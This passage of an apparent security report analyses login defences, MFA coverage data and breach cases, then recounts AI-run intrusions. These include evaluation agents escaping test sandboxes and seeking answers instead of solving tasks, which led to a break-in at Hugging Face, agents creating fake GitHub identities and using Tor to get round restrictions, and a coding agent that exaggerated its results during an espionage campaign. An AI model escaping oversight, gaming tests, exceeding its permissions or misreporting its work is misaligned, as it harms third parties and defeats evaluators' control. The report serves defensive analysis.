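The researchers tested only their own pages, which had been public for more than eight months but received little ordinary traffic. Each page had one defence and a simple login form. A bank might combine the same product with device checks, lockout and staff who investigate unusual logins. Google's scoring is secret and changes over time, and Google has since made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense.

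The paper argues that an attacker can reuse one established account, so the cost per attempt falls towards zero. Its largest test made 100 attempts with each combination of agent and model. The test does not show whether an account would keep its good score after tens of thousands of logins on other people's websites. If Google lowered the score after a few hundred logins, the attacker would need a steady supply of accounts with long histories, which could cost far more than CAPTCHA solutions.

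*Broken Gates* cites some evidence from real attacks, a 2025 study of 22 credential-stuffing groups by Kasada, a bot-protection vendor. About 65% of the attacks used CAPTCHA-solving services and residential proxies, and 85% of the targeted organisations already had bot detection. These figures show that attackers consider the tools worth paying for, but they do not measure how many attempts the detection stopped.

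### Paying with computing time

A website can also require the browser to do some computation for each request. In a proof-of-work challenge, the website sends the browser a random piece of text. The browser then tries one number after another until it finds one that, when combined with the text and put through a hash function, gives a result beginning with a set number of zeros. If the website requires d zeros in binary, the browser needs 2^d tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The website needs only one calculation to check the answer.

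For an attacker who rents processors, the price is

cost per request = t × c / 3,600

where t is the computing time in seconds and c is the hourly price of one processor core. Suppose the challenge takes one second and a core costs $0.04 an hour, an assumed price. A million requests then cost about $11 and use 278 hours of processor time. To cost as much as a CAPTCHA solver that charges $1 per thousand, the challenge would have to take 90 seconds. Customers would have to wait that long too, or longer if they had slow phones. An attacker with specialised hardware could pay less.

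Proof of work has an advantage over a rate limit because the website doesn't need to identify the visitor. An attacker who rents more IP addresses still has to do the same total work, although more processors would finish it sooner. Proof of work is therefore best suited to slowing programs that send huge numbers of requests. It would barely slow an AI agent that works through a website one page at a time. The fastest combination in *Broken Gates* averaged 56 seconds per login, so a one-second challenge would add less than 2% to that time.

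### Letting legitimate agents in

Blocking every automated visitor would turn away customers who send AI agents to shop or fill in forms for them, but filtering by IP address can let in the wrong agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recorded the IP addresses that several agents used. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always connected from data-centre addresses that reputation services had already flagged. Browser-Use and Skyvern also connected through residential proxies in the United States, whose addresses had better reputations. Agents running on a user's own computer used that user's address. A website that blocks data-centre addresses would therefore stop ChatGPT Agent but might admit an attacker using a home connection.

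Signed identities could help with this. The company that runs an agent would publish a public key and sign the agent's requests with the matching private key, much as DPoP signs requests for a session. The website could then recognise the agent wherever it connected from and give it a suitable rate limit. RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, defines a way to sign web requests.

A signature proves which company's agent sent the request, but not that the person directing it has good intentions. Someone with a stolen password could ask a well-known agent to log in, and the signature would still be genuine. *Broken Gates* suggests that users could give an identified agent a secret to show that it acts for them. This would help only if the thief could not also get the secret.

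Attackers can also leave their requests unsigned and pose as human visitors. To make that harder, *Broken Gates* recommends tying trust to a device through attestation, in which a phone or computer provides cryptographic evidence that it is genuine. As with token binding, attestation would hinder attempts to move a trusted account to another machine but might not stop an agent on the owner's device.

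## Where the controls are missing in practice

A range with every control switched on would be as unrealistic as one with none, because few organisations run all the controls everywhere. Estimates of coverage differ widely even for MFA. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that 47% of businesses have it. Liu (2025), who works for the login provider Okta, reports in *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* that 70% of people who log in through Okta use it. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security firm Sophos' review of 661 of its own cases, found MFA lacking in 59% of them. These figures could all be right, because the first is a share of businesses, the second of Okta users and the third of Sophos' cases.

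### Organisations, users, accounts and victims

Suppose nine companies have five employees each and no MFA, and a tenth has 1,000 employees, 900 of whom use MFA. The tenth also has 300 service accounts without MFA and an old remote-access server that accepts a password alone. Over a year, attackers break into two of the small companies and use the old server to break into the large one.

| What is counted | Share with MFA |
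|---|---|
| Companies that use MFA somewhere | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Employees | 900 of 1,045 (86%) |
| Accounts, including service accounts | 900 of 1,345 (67%) |
| Breached companies with MFA where the attacker got in | 0 of 3 (0%) |

The figure is high for employees because one large company employs almost everyone, and low for companies because most are small. The first three rows don't show the old server, which was the only thing that mattered to the attacker who broke into the large company.

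### Coverage by size

DSIT's survey is the best source on organisations because its sample is representative and DSIT sells no security products. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025.

| UK organisations | Any two-factor authentication | Year before |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 47% | 40% |
| Micro businesses (fewer than 10 employees) | 43% | 35% |
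| Large businesses (250 or more) | 90% | Not given |
| Charities | 38% | Not given |

The overall figure is close to the one for micro businesses because most UK businesses are that small. DSIT's other estimates imply there are about 1.4 million businesses, so roughly 750,000 did not report having two-factor authentication. The figure for large businesses comes from only 155 interviews and has a margin of error of about five percentage points. DSIT notes that some of this year's increases in security measures only reverse declines from the year before.

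The survey question covers "any" two-factor authentication for networks or applications, so a company that requires it only for its accounting software counts the same as one that requires it for every login. The answers also depend on what the respondent knows. In micro businesses, the respondent was usually the owner, the chief executive or another manager, and only 3% had someone in an IT role to ask. Some respondents may not have known that their email provider requires a second factor.

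Liu's figures for Okta come from login records, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Liu reports the opposite pattern by size, with MFA adoption generally falling as organisations grow. In January 2025, 77% of users used MFA at organisations with 1,250 to 3,999 employees, compared with 71% at organisations with 4,000 to 19,999.

Both patterns can be true. A large company almost certainly uses MFA somewhere, but it also has more departments, contractors and old systems to bring under the same rules. If a company with 10,000 users matched the 71% average, 2,900 of them would not have used MFA that month. Some of them may have been protected anyway, because Okta counts the methods people used. An employee who always logged in from a familiar laptop might never have been asked for MFA, even if a stranger trying the same password would have been.

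### Coverage by sector

Okta's customers vary more by industry than by size.

| Industry | Share of users with MFA, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology | 87% |
| Healthcare and pharmaceuticals | 74% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 68% |
| Retail | 52% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 42% |

MFA use rose fastest in retail, from 43% a year earlier. Liu expects a further rise because the criminal group Scattered Spider attacked retailers in early 2025. Use also varied by region, with 62% of users having MFA in Japan and 81% in Hong Kong.

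These differences matter when someone builds a range to represent a particular kind of victim. MFA on nearly every account would be realistic for a software company but would make a haulage firm look much better defended than it probably is.

Dark Reading's *Microsoft: Multifactor Adoption Remains Low* reports that 78% of organisations with Active Directory did not use MFA for their user accounts, according to Microsoft's telemetry from 2021. Microsoft was counting organisations and Okta counts users, so the two figures do not show that coverage rose from 22% to 70% in about three years.

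### Phishing-resistant MFA

Far fewer people use the kinds of MFA that a fake login page cannot relay. Among Okta's users, the share who had used one rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in the year to January 2025. Most of the growth came from Okta's own app, FastPass, which rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. The share using text-message codes fell only slightly, from 17.5% to 15.3%, and 93% of users still entered a password at least some of the time.

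The 14% overstates how many people were safe from phishing, because those users may also have had weaker methods, such as text messages, on their accounts. Okta's figures don't show how many organisations had turned off the weaker methods.

Liu published the results in December 2025, but the data are now almost two years old. If the share grew by another 63% during 2025, it would have reached about 23% by January 2026, still leaving more than three-quarters of users relying on passwords alone or on methods an attacker can relay.

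### Lockout, WAFs and device rules

There is much less information about the other controls. DSIT's list of 15 security measures includes neither account lockout nor WAFs. It does include network firewalls, which 74% of businesses have, but these mostly control which machines can connect to which services and don't usually check web form submissions for attacks, so the figure doesn't show how many businesses have WAFs.

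The survey's closest item to conditional access is a rule that staff may use only the organisation's own devices, which applies at 66% of businesses and 35% of charities. The survey does not distinguish between a written rule and a login service that enforces it by refusing unknown laptops.

The default settings (on in Entra, off in Active Directory) are probably the best guide to where lockout is missing. Sophos' cases provide some indirect evidence. Brute-force guessing was the root cause of 15.6% of them, or about 103 break-ins. In each break-in, lockout was missing, too lenient or unable to stop the kind of guessing the attacker used, but the figure doesn't show how often each was the case.

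Range designers therefore have good reason to include accounts both with and without MFA, but they must rely largely on judgement to decide how many websites should have a WAF.

### What break-ins reveal about missing MFA

Sophos' cases date from November 2024 to October 2025. The share that lacked MFA fell to 59% from 64% a year earlier. Of the victims, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees and 56% had 250 or fewer. The 59% may range from companies with no MFA at all to companies that had left it off a single VPN.

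Sophos attributes 67% of its cases to identity problems, such as guessed passwords, phishing and stolen tokens, and 16% to software flaws. Verizon and Mandiant both traced nearly a third of break-ins to software flaws. The gap could come from differences in the victims or the method, since Sophos looks for the root cause of an intrusion rather than the attacker's first step. In 42% of its cases, investigators knew that the attacker had valid credentials but not how the attacker got them, often because the victim kept too few logs.

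Mandiant's cloud cases look more like Sophos' results. SecurityWeek reports that attackers got in through voice phishing in 23% of them, stolen credentials in 16%, email phishing in 15% and software flaws in 6%. Login controls therefore matter more in the cloud than across Mandiant's cases overall. But these shares don't show how many cases lacked MFA. Attackers often phone a help desk because MFA has stopped them from using a password.

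Using data from a partner that checks the settings of cloud services, Verizon found that 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account with MFA switched off on a service that rents out servers and storage. On Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, the figure was 14%. These are shares of organisations, not administrators, so a company with 200 protected administrators and one unprotected one is part of the 37%.

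Suppliers are often slow to close these gaps even after someone finds them. In a separate dataset of 7,513 findings of missing or badly configured MFA on suppliers' cloud accounts, half were fixed within about a month, but roughly 32% stayed open. Only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs. The delay matters because third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, according to Verizon.

### Why the samples are biased

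Organisations without MFA are easier to break into, so they make up a larger share of victims than of all organisations. Brett Winterford of Okta told Dark Reading that attackers have little reason to bypass MFA while other accounts need only a username and password. If m is the share of all organisations that lack MFA, and an organisation without it is R times as likely to appear among the cases, then

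share of cases lacking MFA = mR / (mR + 1 − m)

If 40% of organisations lacked MFA and lacking it doubled the risk, 57% of cases would involve an organisation without it. Working backwards from Sophos' 59% gives the following results.

| How much more likely an organisation without MFA is to appear | Share of all organisations without MFA that would produce 59% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 59% |
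| 2 times | 42% |
| 5 times | 22% |
| 10 times | 13% |

The 59% is therefore consistent with most organisations having MFA. Nobody knows the right value of R for Sophos' cases, and other kinds of selection also affect the figure. About 69% of the cases came from customers who pay Sophos to monitor their systems all the time. These customers may take more precautions than the average small company, which would push the 59% down.

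Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, describes a similar filter. A breach enters Verizon's dataset only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it, and the details reach one of Verizon's contributors. The breach count therefore excludes attacks abandoned at an MFA prompt.

Combining DSIT's survey with Sophos' cases does not give a reliable estimate of how well MFA works, because the two sources define a lack of MFA differently and sample different populations. A company that protects its email but not its VPN has "any" two-factor authentication in DSIT's survey, yet investigators could record MFA as lacking after a break-in through the VPN. About 53% of UK businesses did not report two-factor authentication, and 59% of Sophos' cases lacked MFA. With these figures, the formula gives R ≈ 1.3, which would imply that MFA barely helps. Meyer and colleagues'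 comparison of accounts on one login service is much better evidence of MFA's effect.

Okta's data has the opposite bias. Its customers already pay for a product that makes MFA easy to switch on, so its 70% is probably higher than the share of all employees who use MFA. The data also covers only logins that pass through Okta's service. If a customer has an old VPN with its own passwords, employees who use it can count as protected in Okta's data even though an attacker could log in to the VPN with just a password.

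### Providers that now require MFA

Login and cloud providers can close some gaps by refusing password-only logins. Okta began requiring MFA for its administrator console in 2024, and Liu reports that every customer's administrators were using MFA by August 2025.

In October 2024, Microsoft started requiring MFA for Azure's web portal. It extended the rule to the Microsoft 365 admin centre in February 2025 and began applying it to command-line tools in October 2025. Google Cloud announced in November 2024 that it would phase in mandatory MFA for all users by the end of 2025. Snowflake announced a staged ban on password-only logins in December 2024.

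These rules mostly cover people who manage cloud systems. They may not cover an employee who only reads email, and they don't cover a company's old VPN. Microsoft's requirement also doesn't apply to the identities that applications use, which attackers misused in several of the campaigns described earlier.

Snowflake's rules may partly explain its lower figure in Verizon's data, 14% compared with 37%. Verizon suggests that customers learned from a series of thefts in 2024. Data from a single point in time cannot show which explanation is right, but both imply that gaps can close quickly once a provider or its customers have a strong reason to act.

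### Four logins without MFA

Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the US East Coast, found a ransom note on its computers on 7 May 2021. Joseph Blount, then its chief executive, told a Senate committee the following month that the attackers had used an old VPN profile that was not supposed to be in use. It required only a password. The attackers had that password, which Blount said was a complicated one, so a stricter password policy would not have helped. Colonial shut the pipeline for five days, which led to fuel shortages in several states, and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the US government later recovered. Either MFA or deleting the old profile would probably have stopped this login.

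Change Healthcare processes medical claims and payments for much of the US health system. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth, told Congress in May 2024 that attackers had used stolen credentials on 12 February to enter a remote desktop portal. The portal had no MFA, although UnitedHealth's policy required it for internet-facing systems. The attackers moved through the network and copied data, then released ransomware nine days after getting in. Pharmacies and hospitals had trouble processing claims for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people.

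MFA would probably have stopped the attackers at that portal, but it is less certain to have prevented the whole breach, because a group with stolen credentials and a valuable target might have looked for another way in. Other defences also had nine days to stop the attack, and none of them did.

In 2024, a criminal group stole data from many Snowflake customers whose accounts had no MFA. Mandiant reported that June that the group had logged in with passwords collected by malware, some of them stolen years earlier. Many of the passwords had never been changed. Mandiant found no evidence that the group had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. One victim, AT&T, lost records of the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers.

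MFA would probably have stopped most of these logins, because stolen passwords were all the group had. Limiting access to a company's own network addresses could also have helped, and Mandiant noted that the affected accounts had no such limit.

Microsoft's breach began in a test tenant, a separate set of cloud accounts that the company no longer used for real work. In late November 2023, a Russian state group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard sprayed passwords at a small number of accounts. The group made only a few attempts to avoid lockouts and connected through residential proxies. One of the accounts had a guessable password and no MFA.

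The group used that account to reach an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems. It then used the application to create more applications and gave them access to employees' mailboxes, including those of senior leaders. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. Microsoft later said that the group had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code and internal systems.

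MFA on the test account would probably have blocked the first login, but not the later misuse of the application. Removing the application's unnecessary privileges would probably have kept the group out of the mailboxes even after that login.

### Break-ins despite MFA

The intruder Storm-2949 talked employees into approving MFA prompts, yet a count of organisations with MFA would have included its victims as protected. Verizon mentions a similar campaign from February 2025, in which attackers posed as senior government officials and used device-code phishing to get past MFA on Microsoft 365 accounts.

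In another case from 2025, attackers bypassed the login. Salesloft Drift is a sales tool that customers connect to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to Verizon, attackers obtained the tokens that let Drift into its customers' Salesforce systems, then used them to copy data. Verizon lists Google and Zscaler among the victims. It does not say whether the victims required MFA, but MFA would have done little to stop this attack. In November, the same group used another supplier, Gainsight, to enter 285 more Salesforce systems.

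Kutscher reports that long-lived tokens of this kind were a common target in Mandiant's 2025 cases. Their lifetime matters as much as their number. Even if a company requires MFA for every employee, a token from a forgotten trial of sales software can keep working for years.

### One forgotten login

UnitedHealth had an MFA policy and Microsoft sells MFA to much of the world, but at both companies the attackers used an account that was much less protected than the average one. A range that copies only the average account would therefore leave out the weakness the attackers exploited.

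Two simulated companies could each have 1,000 accounts, 950 of them with MFA. In the first, the 50 unprotected accounts belong to temporary staff who can see only their own shifts. In the second, one of the 50 belongs to a former administrator and still works on an old VPN. Both companies have 95% MFA coverage, but in the second, an agent that finds the former administrator's password can do serious damage.

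Where a gap is also determines which agents can use it. An old VPN matters mainly to an agent that starts outside the network, while a test application with too many privileges could help one that is already inside. In Martin-Vegue's example of how to use Verizon's data, a hospital has MFA on its email and patient records but not on its VPN. A range with that pattern would be more realistic than one with MFA on a random 95% of accounts, because real gaps tend to be in systems that are old, hard to update or outside the main login service.

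Not every simulated company needs a gap of this kind. If Verizon's 37% applied to the organisations a range is meant to represent, about four in ten simulated networks would have a cloud administrator without MFA. An agent's average score across all the networks would then depend on both how quickly it finds such a gap and how well it copes when there isn't one.

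## What AI-run intrusions met in real networks

Since late 2025, investigators have described several break-ins in which AI carried out much of the attack. Spies or criminals directed most of them, but in a few, AI agents taking a hacking test attacked organisations unconnected to it. The published accounts usually describe how the attackers got in, with much less detail on which controls kept attackers out.

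### Claude Code against about 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the group picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators posed as employees of security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people made the main decisions, such as whether to exploit a flaw or use a stolen password.

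Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the one break-in it describes step by step, Claude spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a software flaw and exploiting it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. No stolen password was needed to get in. Once inside the networks, though, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on databases and other internal services, where multi-factor authentication could have blocked some logins.

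Anthropic does not say which login or perimeter controls Claude encountered, or why most of the attempted intrusions failed. Some targets may have had MFA or no exploitable flaw. Anthropic may have cut off other attempts when it banned the group's accounts over the following ten days. Claude also exaggerated its results and claimed to have credentials that did not work, so even a log of its failed logins would be hard to interpret.

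At its busiest, the group's system made several requests per second, which is more than 100 a minute. The traffic that reached any one victim may have been much lighter, because the agents worked on several targets at once, or much heavier, if Claude was running scanners. Anthropic can see only how customers use Claude, so its figure doesn't show whether a victim's rate limit would have caught the traffic.

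### FortiGate devices that accepted a password alone

A campaign against FortiGate devices, which are firewalls that also provide VPN access, left more evidence about failures because Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans and notes on a publicly accessible server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that got into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker searched for management pages that faced the internet and tried common passwords on them. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices, and attributes the campaign's success to exposed pages, weak passwords and the lack of a second factor.

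AI had a smaller role here than in the GTG-1002 campaign. The attacker used at least two commercial language models to write tools and plan attacks, but ran the operation personally. The case therefore shows how AI can help someone with limited skills, rather than what an agent can do alone.

The devices' settings contained VPN passwords, which let the attacker into internal networks. The attacker then took over Active Directory at several organisations. Attempts to exploit other systems mostly failed. According to the notes, some services had the latest updates, some ports were closed, and some flaws did not apply to the victim's version of Windows or other software. The notes described one victim's main targets as "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to easier targets after meeting stronger defences.

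MFA on the management pages and VPNs would probably have stopped most of the break-ins, because the attacker had only passwords. However, the attacker's recorded failures were due to software updates and closed ports, not MFA. AWS does not say how many FortiGate devices the attacker tried and failed to enter, so we can't use the campaign to compare devices with and without MFA.

IP reputation might also have helped. AWS lists two addresses the attacker used, both active throughout the operation. A blocklist that added them within a week could have protected later victims, at least until the attacker rented new addresses.

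### Failed guesses and stolen application credentials

Published counts of blocked logins are rare, but one exists for Storm-0940, the group that used ARTEX agents in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the group's password guessing peaked at 2,900 attempts a minute on 11 October and that 48 accounts each had more than 1,000 failed attempts. The agents evidently kept trying accounts that were already locked.

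A spray of about 151,000 guesses would normally find few passwords, if any. The Hacker News' *Azure CLI Password Spray Hits at Least 78 Microsoft Accounts* (2026) describes an automated campaign in June that made 81 million attempts and got into at least 78 accounts. It does not mention AI. At the same success rate, Storm-0940 could have expected

151,000 × 78 / 81,000,000 ≈ 0.15 accounts.

That rate already reflects whatever lockout and MFA the June targets had, so Storm-0940's failure is an ordinary result for password spraying against Microsoft accounts. It does not show how many guesses would have succeeded without lockout, or whether the agents guessed better than a simple program would have.

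The group's stolen ConnectWise application credentials, which worked without a user present, were much more effective. Tom's Hardware counts more than 200 logins in under four minutes with four credentials, or about 13 a minute per credential. A limit of 100 logins a minute per credential would not have stopped them. Each customer would also have seen only a few of the logins, because the agents moved from one customer to the next every few seconds.

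The agents connected from the same range of addresses throughout, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The login service would have refused them if it had accepted these applications only from ConnectWise's own addresses. It is unclear whether customers could have set such a rule for a supplier's application.

iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports a separate wave of attempts against 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade. The attempts failed, mostly because the targets did not use ConnectWise.

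### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, in an isolated environment without direct internet access. Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They reached the internet through flaws in the service that supplied software to the test environment, and guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions.

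OpenAI's technical report covers the route in detail. The table shows the steps at which a login or perimeter control could have mattered.

| Step | What the agents used | Control they met, as far as OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as Hugging Face users | 14 users' access tokens, which one agent found in a public dataset | None |
| Entering the production systems | Datasets that exploited flaws in the service that processes them | None |
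| Reading secrets inside the production systems | Credentials from the machines they had entered | Permissions refused one agent, but others got secrets with different access |
| Reaching protected code repositories | Stolen VPN credentials | A network restriction, which the VPN let them bypass |

MFA on the users' accounts would not have stopped the agents from using these tokens. The agents may not have needed the tokens, since members of the public can sign up to Hugging Face and upload datasets. OpenAI does not say whether the agents tried to register their own accounts.

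Hugging Face had limited access to its code by network location, but the agents got around this by using stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to the VPN. A rule that admitted only company devices might have blocked that machine. OpenAI's account does not mention a device check or an MFA prompt at the VPN, so it is unclear whether the agents passed one or never encountered one.

The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. In SC Media, David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, says the agents took over 17,000 actions, most of which led nowhere. Spread over three days, that would be about four a minute. That pace might never have triggered an ordinary rate limit, although one action can send many requests.

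Narrow permissions did stop one GPT-5.6 agent, which had obtained a server's temporary credentials but could not use them to read the wider system's secrets. Other agents had credentials with more access and went further.

OpenAI's own controls failed in a similar way. On 5 and 6 July, after an earlier break-in, staff removed a shared password from new tests and blocked the flawed functions that agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. When OpenAI's network filter blocked another agent's direct connection, that agent also went through the software service, which the filter did not cover.

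Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not act on several signs that agents were breaking out of test environments. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

An independent review fills only some of the gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. The analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. Hugging Face published its own post-mortem, and one of its staff told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

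### Agents with fake GitHub accounts

Account registration is another control that an agent can face before it attacks anyone. AISI saw agents get past registration in July 2026, during 122 test runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public also safely examined suspicious code from an agent by opening it in an isolated environment.

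GitHub's registration process did not stop the agent from getting accounts. AISI's post does not mention a CAPTCHA or phone check, so the agent may have passed one, or GitHub may not have required one. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and followed them, so they would not have faced any check at sign-up.

Address-based controls had some effect. The agent got around some restrictions on GitHub by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Websites can block Tor fairly easily because its exit addresses are public. AISI's security staff discovered the incident when they saw Tor traffic leaving a test machine.

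Identity checks may face more determined attackers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy systems captured records of a campaign against cryptocurrency exchanges, in which attackers used real-time deepfakes to try to pass identity checks. The article gives no success rate.

### The warnings of November 2026

By November, several governments were warning about agentic offensive frameworks, systems such as ARTEX that coordinate AI agents to plan and carry out an intrusion. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on 24 November, and CISA followed on 30 November. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies and other organisations, but MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not say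 how many.

CISA says the frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations. The NCSC likewise blames easy targets such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. If the agencies are right, controls that work against human attackers should still help.

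| Agency | Advice on login and perimeter controls |
|---|---|
| CISA | Use phishing-resistant MFA, end older login methods, expose fewer systems to the internet |
| UK NCSC | Challenge bots, limit requests per account, API token and session, slow down account creation |
| NCSC Ireland | Limit account creation, detect bots, watch for large-scale misuse of APIs |
| FBI | Restrict administrative services to trusted networks, look for unusual activity on important APIs and portals |

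The advice from Ireland comes from Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), and the FBI's comes from Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026).

No single defence would have stopped all the intrusions above. Phishing-resistant MFA would probably have protected the FortiGate devices, but not the Hugging Face tokens or the ConnectWise applications. Limits on account creation might have hindered the agent on GitHub. The FBI also recommends scanning code for exposed credentials, which could prevent thefts that a login page would not detect. In one case Microsoft investigated, attackers went from searching GitHub for secrets to stealing data from a cloud key store in five minutes, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」* ("From reconnaissance to privileged access in just minutes", 2026).

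Address blocking looks less promising as a lasting defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found attackers can change their network address and the name their software reports. Bursts of traffic are a more reliable sign of an attack, because ARTEX's agents work in parallel and do not disguise their activity by default. @IT reports that Microsoft also observed decoys and deliberately slow responses reducing attack traffic, but gives no figure.

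Forgotten systems may need more attention than before. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) summarises a briefing based on a meeting of more than 800 security chiefs, some of whose organisations had suffered attacks. Attackers had entered through routes including forgotten systems, sign-up pages, password resets and leaked keys. Fastly sells perimeter defences, but the list does not particularly favour its products. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that skilled human attackers had to save their attention for valuable targets, whereas agents can examine everyone's old websites and interfaces. Help Net Security reports that he recommends removing whatever an organisation does not need.

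### Attempts that nobody counts

To measure how well a control works, researchers need to know how many attackers met it and how many got through. The accounts rarely contain both numbers.

| Case | Published attempts | Published successes | Why the others failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | Not disclosed |
| FortiGate devices | Not disclosed | Over 600 devices | Not disclosed for the devices |
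| Storm-0940's password guesses | Over 151,000 logins at eight organisations | None | Lockout affected almost 98%; the rest unclear |
| Storm-0940's ConnectWise credentials | Over 2,250 organisations | Over 300, in a separate count by Huntress | Mostly not disclosed |

The figures of 300 and 2,250 come from different companies and may cover different logins, so dividing one by the other, which gives 13%, may not give the true success rate. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the targeting failed, and notes that Microsoft did not say how many customers the attackers compromised. Microsoft uses 2,250 to count attempted logins, but The Vanguard USA's article on the FBI alert describes access to that many customers. Legal 500's summary of the same alert mentions only attempts.

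Like Verizon's breach data, these accounts probably leave out most attacks stopped by an MFA prompt. Companies have little reason to announce them, and many would not know that the attacker was an AI agent. Leaving out these failures makes agents look more successful than they are, although the accounts also miss intrusions that nobody has discovered, which has the opposite effect.

The victims are also not a fair sample of organisations in general, or of companies with a given set of login controls. The FortiGate attacker searched for exposed management pages, Storm-0940 relied on customers' trust in one supplier, and agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred it held the answers they were looking for.

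The incidents during tests need to be interpreted with extra care because the developers or evaluators had removed safeguards. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI's agents ran without its usual filters and instructions, and one model was an internal research prototype. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, attempts to break into other systems fell by more than 99%.

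That result concerns whether agents try to attack, not whether they can. A criminal may use a model without such safeguards, and the FBI found that the ARTEX systems it examined ran mostly on inexpensive DeepSeek models. The test incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave. They are better evidence of what a capable agent can do when nothing restrains it, though they don't show how it would fare against MFA.

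Decoys could supply some of the missing counts, because they record attackers whether or not the attack succeeds. A security company could put up pairs of fake login portals that differ only in whether they require a second factor, and plant working passwords for both where agents are likely to find them. It could then count how many agents got in, how many looked for another route and how many left. The company would have to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, and an agent might give up on an unimportant decoy sooner than on a bank.

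## How much the controls cut success when attempts are cheap and parallel

Storm-0940's agents made more than 151,000 failed login attempts, and a million more failures would have mattered little to the group. Repeated attempts eventually get an attacker past some controls but not others, and security researchers disagree about how many controls can be beaten this way.

In its April 2026 technical post on Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that some defences make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", and that language models get through tedious steps quickly when run at large scale. Anthropic was writing about protections that make software flaws harder to exploit, so applying its argument to login pages is an extrapolation.

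In Help Net Security, Florian Roth extends this to the choice of targets, arguing that agents have the capacity to examine everyone. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the older assumption that there are too few experts to attack everyone. Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which used to face few expert attacks even if its defences were weak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and the servers behind mobile apps.

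The MalwareTech security blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that this overstates the change, because attackers have always automated their work. Anthropic's post also contains evidence that volume has limits. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. Volume also attracts attention. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects agents to run into honeypots and other traps because they currently favour speed over stealth.

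### Friction and hard barriers

Friction makes each attempt slower or more expensive but leaves some chance of success, so an attacker with enough time and money will probably succeed eventually. A hard barrier requires something the attacker lacks and cannot get by repeating the attempt, such as the private key of a passkey.

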